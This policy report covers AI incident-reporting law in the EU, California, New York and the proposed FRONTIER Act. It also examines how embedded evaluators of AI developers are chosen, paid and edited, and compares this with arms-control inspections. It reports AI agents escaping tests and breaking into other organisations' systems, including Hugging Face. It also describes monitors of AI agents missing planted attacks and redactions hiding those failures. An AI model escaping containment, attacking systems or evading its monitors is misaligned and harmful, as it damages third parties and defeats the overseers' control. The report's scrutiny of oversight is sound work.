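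### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

The deadlines are in a separate code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company's report covers the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and must submit a final report within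 60 days of the incident's resolution.

OpenAI has signed the code. If the Medicare portal had been European and the intrusion had counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. Signatories also promise to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report incidents. This makes it harder for signatories to claim ignorance of an incident that outsiders already know about.

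### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission would not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

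By then Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent the requests on the panel's advice.

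On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in its first four months the Commission had publicly used only its power to request documents and information, one of several investigative powers it holds.

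It may not have been ready to use the others, because a right to a model's weights is of little use without a secure place to run them. In September it was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected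 the EU market, as had happened at Hugging Face.

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be able to investigate only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents. The official's reading would let it investigate the research model too, but a company's duties would begin only when its model escapes, which is too late for the most useful precautions.

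Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits the facts better because OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. But it also depends on the Act's duties applying during research, which a court may have to decide. Until then, developers can dispute the Commission's right to ask about models they use only internally, which are often their most capable.

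### California and New York

California's SB 53 expressly covers developers' internal use of their models. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

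The Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to test a model or enter a developer's systems, and the law as signed in 2025 does not require an independent audit. The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it also involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

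California has audit rules that took effect in 2026, but its privacy regulator wrote them to protect personal data. Businesses whose handling of personal data creates significant risks must complete yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due from the largest businesses in April 2028. The auditor can be an employee if the business protects the auditor's independence. These audits could reveal weak protection of users' data at an AI company, but they could not reveal whether its agents had escaped a test.

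New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. New York will get reports faster than California does, but the law gives it no right to test a model to check whether a report is accurate.

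Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that American state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. An attorney general can still demand documents in an ordinary investigation, but usually only after suspecting a violation, and in these states that suspicion would often come from the developer's own report.

### The FRONTIER Act

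Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would create federal duties in three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports and a public report on each new model |
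| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. It drops California's requirement of death or injury, so any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that break out of a test and attack another company seem to be a clear example. Reports would go to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department.

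The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but the bill does not let this official issue subpoenas, question staff or enter a company's systems. The report need contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless later regulations require more. After an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment by a licensed verifier, but the bill has no equivalent for smaller developers. Senator Markey's proposed board, which would have subpoena power, would provide some of the missing investigative powers for cyber incidents.

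### Audits and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit in which an outside auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with its own safety framework. The auditor would describe any material deviation and the reason for it. A developer could make the audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework, so the bill has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

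The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit, with nothing redacted, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also make it harder to check the auditor's work later, particularly if the auditor leaves with few notes.

The government's access to the audit is less clear. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general only a redacted report. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit. The sponsors should resolve this conflict, because an official who sees only the redacted text can't tell whether the redactions hide a secret or a violation.

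The verifier of a very large developer would have a harder task. It would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first. It would also have to describe any material limit on its access. The verifier would have to file a new report within seven days if the precautions stopped being adequate, and alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

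The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying this definition requires a value judgment, unlike checking whether a company ran a promised test. Two verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its medical uses justify a small chance of disaster. A finding of adequacy therefore resembles the Dogger Bank commissioners' ruling on the degree of blame, and readers should give it less weight than the facts in the report.

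The bill has several rules to keep auditors and verifiers independent. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, apart from the auditor's fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A verifier would need a licence, and to get one it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the bill shields them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence is their main incentive to do the job well.

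The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence and on whether there were enough of them. Verifiers would have perhaps a handful of very large developers as customers, so they could easily come to depend on one client.

A developer that refused a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. After 300 days the total could reach $300 million, the same as the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of about $10 billion.

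### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings of fact and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

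The government has already restricted AI models without such a procedure. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Outsiders had no established facts for judging the dispute.

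Under the bill, Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, seen the information behind the order and made the Secretary show that the evidence was adequate. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A government that gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to avoid the procedure.

The bill would also override state laws on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as examples. Developers would have one set of rules, and state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue over violations. But states could not add the investigative powers that the bill leaves out. The bill also does not protect whistleblowers, though employees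 often know about an incident before outsiders do.

The House referred the bill to committee, and it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Britain and Australia

The UK AI Security Institute has technical expertise but no statutory power, so it cannot require developers to give it access to their models. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Access came slowly at first, but by the end of 2024 the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September 2026 parliamentarians called for an AI regulator. If the government agrees, it could give the institute legal powers, or give those powers to a separate body and keep the institute as a technical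 adviser. Developers might share less with the institute if it could also punish them.

An Australian parliamentary committee recommended independent audits in its final report. Audits would complement the mandatory incident reporting that the government accepted in November after reviewing the Medicare case. OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the intrusion, and a reporting duty would not have shortened that delay. An auditor who found that nobody was checking the agents' runs could have raised the problem beforehand.

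### The voluntary alternative

Much of the access governments have today depends on voluntary commitments. The American government has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and by May 2026 it had similar ones with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to Perez. An executive order of June 2026 did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and its dates followed on 3 December.

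Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

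Defenders of self-policing argue that developers understand their own systems best and can open them to outsiders faster than a legislature can agree on definitions. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for their view. The outside investigators published their findings four weeks after OpenAI agreed to let them in. The Commission, which has the strongest legal powers in the world, was still reading replies to its questions in December. A voluntary agreement is also easier to revise than a law, whose list of reportable events may soon be out of date.

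OpenAI kept its own response to the incident out of the outside investigators' inquiry, and they had no power to compel answers about it. The Commission can put the excluded questions to the company and fine it for a misleading reply, provided the courts accept that the Act applies. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen also warned that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough. The same pressure could lead a company to postpone an inquiry that would delay a release.

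Voluntary cooperation may also depend on the threat of compulsion. In late June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest and without a legal order. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, but it had just seen that refusing could lead to a forced withdrawal.

Promises also cover only the companies that make them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, which would apply to their competitors too.

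## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside investigators

Where no law compels a developer to admit outside investigators, the developer decides whom to admit and on what terms. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised that their companies would go beyond brief inquiries like the one into the Hugging Face attack and accept embedded evaluators. These are outside investigators who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a continuing period. Their independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, who sets the scope of their work, who decides which staff they may talk to, and who edits their report.

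An investigator can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in another. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack took no fee, but OpenAI limited their questions and redacted their report. By contrast, a listed company pays its auditor and has a large say in choosing it, but professional standards set the scope of the audit, and the company cannot edit the auditor's opinion.

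The controls also distort a report in different ways. A company that selects its investigators can pass over its critics, and one that pays them can drop a firm for finding too many problems. If it chooses the interviewees, it can avoid people who remember things that nobody wrote down. Investigators know what an editor has removed from their report, but they may never learn what they missed because their scope was too narrow.

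### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on selection and payment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

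The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors a fixed rate from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The worst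 polluters made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives and did not require finding more honest auditors. But the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

The result applies best to evaluators who earn fees from the companies they assess. It is less relevant to METR, which takes no payment, although METR still needs companies to give it access. A chimney reading is also easier to check than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. A second team could repeat parts of an AI evaluation, such as a test of whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour, but two honest teams might still disagree about the overall risk. Gujarat also had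 hundreds of factories and a regulator that could punish them, whereas there are few frontier AI developers.

The experiment offers no evidence about the other three controls. In both groups, the state prescribed what the auditors had to measure, and no factory could shorten the list or black out a reading. Scope and editing caused most of the trouble in the negotiations between AI companies and evaluators in autumn 2026.

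### The negotiations over publication

Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

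The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time, which would prevent evaluators from comparing companies. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

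Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

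These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers. OpenAI described a narrower power, but a company that decides which facts are confidential can control much of a report without approving the whole text.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The five controls differ considerably between the two companies.

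| Control | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and can often approve individual team members |
| Payment | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic provides laptops and offices | METR takes no fee; OpenAI provides computing and tools to Apollo Research and Transluce |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices, outside three closed subjects | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
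| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI chooses or approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce may consult |
| Editing | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Terms differ, and OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo |

Reuters reported that six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has told its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

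METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reasons to check a text on that subject before publication. But it has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, so SecureBio has to write its assessment knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand its access.

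Payment is a larger concern with Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, while non-profits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so a critical report could put much more than the evaluation fee at risk. Evaluators argued in an open letter that a developer's embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with that developer.

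OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months. It will assess four claims, which OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, sets out in two stages:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
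3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

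Goodfire, whose software analyses the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to fix problems. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. This work is useful, but it is closer to engineering support than to an independent investigation. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire clearly values its independence, though its investors may still hope for another offer.

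Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving members of the assessment team and choosing which of its staff the assessors speak to. It also reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms rest mostly on the published terms.

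The agreements also leave out compliance. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that they have no access to Slack, its internal messaging system. Apollo's third claim comes closest to covering compliance, because it concerns what has happened inside the company. But an assessor could confirm all four claims without learning whether OpenAI staff had ignored an alert, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

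### What staff may say

Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the fact. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, and a refusal to confirm would be public. But the request shows OpenAI what somebody has disclosed, and with few people on the approved list, OpenAI may easily guess who. The rule also gives the company most control over facts that nobody recorded, which are the main reason to interview staff.

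Employees had recent reason to be cautious. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

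All three had been closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi, and they objected to the November agreements. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

Without the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule. A standing body could examine such a dispute if its mandate covered retaliation. But the effect on other staff does not depend much on who was right, because employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less than the rules allow. Before an assessment begins, a developer could give its staff a written list of what they may share and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. METR proposed in October that developers also allow interviews with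 no manager present.

### How redaction changes a conclusion

An outsider who reads an unredacted report can tell the public whether the company's redactions were fair. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by models and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) explained that by March 2026 it was applying four criteria to such redactions. This kind of review works well if the redacted passages do little to change the conclusion.

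Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

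Someone who read only the public report could therefore have accepted the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, while good monitoring could work for longer. METR's review corrects the impression, but readers still can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is than the public report suggested.

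Honest redaction can produce this kind of bias, because describing a monitor's failures may help someone evade it more than describing its successes would. Suppose a monitor catches seven of ten planted attacks, and the company publishes the seven successes but withholds the three failures for security. Readers then see a perfect record. The company could prevent this by publishing the overall score, which an outside evaluator could confirm, and redacting only the details of the failures.

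The problem was greater in METR's next report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff had worked with internal data from mid-August to late October and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

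METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Although METR was independent on payment and free to state its conclusions, it acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its statement, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

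Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. October's narrower redaction rules may therefore produce fuller reports. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. That offers some reassurance that they are accurate, although McCandlish is not an outsider.

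Evaluators have published unwelcome findings under company terms before. METR (2026) wrote in May that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's publications list, its staff also found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic (in March) and OpenAI (in October) use to monitor their agents. Still, depending on a developer's permission limits which questions METR can ask, and a less established evaluator would find it harder to publish bad news. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access.

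### Other ways to choose and pay investigators

Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. It worked in Gujarat, but only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they have different skills. Assigning Goodfire to study a company's incident response, or SecureBio to inspect its training code, would waste their expertise. Random selection is more useful within an inquiry. Investigators could draw interviewees at random from a full staff list and choose test runs the same way. The company would then not control either sample, even if it had chosen the investigators.

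A levy would make developers pay into a common fund under a formula set by law. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A levy could reduce that risk and pay for the kind of computing that OpenAI supplied free in the Hugging Face inquiry. But American bank supervision shows how a levy could fail. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue between 2003 and 2008. The office supervised Washington Mutual leniently until the bank collapsed in 2008. An AI levy would have only a few large payers, so the law should prevent any of them from reducing its payment or choosing a different supervisor.

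A public panel of officials or independent experts would choose an evaluator for each case. The United States came close to trying this with credit ratings, after agencies chosen and paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave high grades to securities that later failed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board. A panel for AI would face the same opposition from companies that prefer to choose their own evaluators. It would also need protection from capture, such as fixed terms and a public record of its choices.

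Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident examiners, officials who work inside the largest banks all year. In a collection of comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. A bank also cannot legally dismiss its examiners or negotiate what they may see, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

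Even large teams with legal powers can miss a great deal. The main regulator of American national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld some information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings they did receive. To keep examiners from getting too close to a bank, American law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they examined, and supervisors rotate examiners between banks.

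Of these remedies, a levy combined with a public panel would most change how investigators are chosen and paid, and resident examiners with legal powers would most improve their access. None of them settles who edits the report. To settle that, the law would have to specify which kinds of information a company may remove and require someone other than the company to decide disputed cases.

### The shortage of qualified people

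The main practical objection is that few people are qualified to do this work, and most of them work for AI developers or recently did. METR alone has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and taken on assessments inside both companies. A panel that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might have almost nobody to appoint. If it accepted such people, it would need to publish their ties and keep them from investigating their former employers. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would worsen the shortage.

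More money would help, but slowly, because training a good investigator takes longer than raising the money to hire one. METR, for example, secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A standing body could also hire people from accident boards and financial regulators who already know how to interview witnesses, preserve evidence and trace who approved a decision. The few AI specialists could then concentrate on the models.

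Krell doubts that a small team can cover a frontier developer. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the audits of large computer systems he has seen, the findings came from the areas auditors had time to reach, and the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He is right about teams that look only where they have time to. But a team that draws a random sample from a complete list can estimate what it has missed, as the investigators at OpenAI did with messages from the agents' board. Six people could do the same with incident reports or test runs, provided the developer gave them the full list and let them draw the sample themselves.

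## Inspection rights in arms control

In 2026 AI developers worried that outside evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. Governments had the same worry about their missile factories and nuclear weapons stores during the Cold War, yet they eventually let in inspectors from hostile states. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set rules for counting weapons at known sites. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention then worked out how to open a secret building to inspectors without revealing what it was for. Nuclear inspectors had to learn to look for sites that a government had not declared.

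### The American offer of inspection anywhere

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States set aside its demand for inspections in the late 1960s, which probably helped start talks on long-range missiles. For the next ten years the two sides negotiated limits that each could check by satellite.

The Reagan administration revived the demand in its most extreme form. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva under which inspectors could go anywhere at any time and no government could refuse them. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal shocked other governments, since the Americans and Soviets had not yet exchanged even routine inspections. In March 1987 American negotiators made a similar proposal for the INF Treaty, which would ban ground-launched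 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

The United States gave up little by making the demand as long as the Soviet Union rejected it. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government surprised the Americans by accepting it, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection regime than Washington was ready for.

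In August the United States presented a narrower plan that allowed far fewer surprise inspections of suspect facilities and dropped the idea of stationing inspectors at missile factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Officials denied that this was a retreat. They said the two sides now meant to eliminate these missiles completely instead of keeping 100 warheads each, and that a total ban was easier to police.

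This is true of known bases, where a single missile would prove a violation, but less convincing for secret sites, because a ban does not make a hidden missile easier to find. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, gave a better explanation in an interview the same day, warning that the Soviets might use verification to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty. The United States had thought of itself as the inspector and then realised that it would be inspected too. European allies also had doubts about inspections on their territory.

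Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that officials were still considering a stricter option, challenge inspections at two hours' notice. The final treaty contained no such right, and an American official responsible for carrying out the treaty told a National Academies audience that it was not "an anyplace, anytime" inspection treaty.

### Counting missiles at declared sites

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations, when they signed the treaty. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Between 30 and 90 days later, inspectors visited the listed sites, apart from the missile factories, and counted what was there. Later inspectors could compare their own counts with this baseline.

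Each side could then make short-notice inspections for 13 years. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) gives the yearly quota as 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, for a total of 185. The inspecting side announced a team's arrival at least 16 hours ahead, but did not name the site until at least four hours after the team was due to land. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, the host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. A team of up to ten inspectors could stay at the site for 24 hours, or 32 if their escorts agreed.

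A size rule kept these visits from turning into a general search. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher, but they could only measure smaller ones from outside. They could not take photographs themselves, so the escorts took them at the inspectors' request, with an instant camera that made a print for each side. One person from each side also signed every measurement, so the two governments could not easily argue later about what the team had seen.

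A factory at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, needed a different arrangement. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 there and planned to keep assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The negotiators therefore restored the provision for resident inspectors, which the United States had dropped in August.

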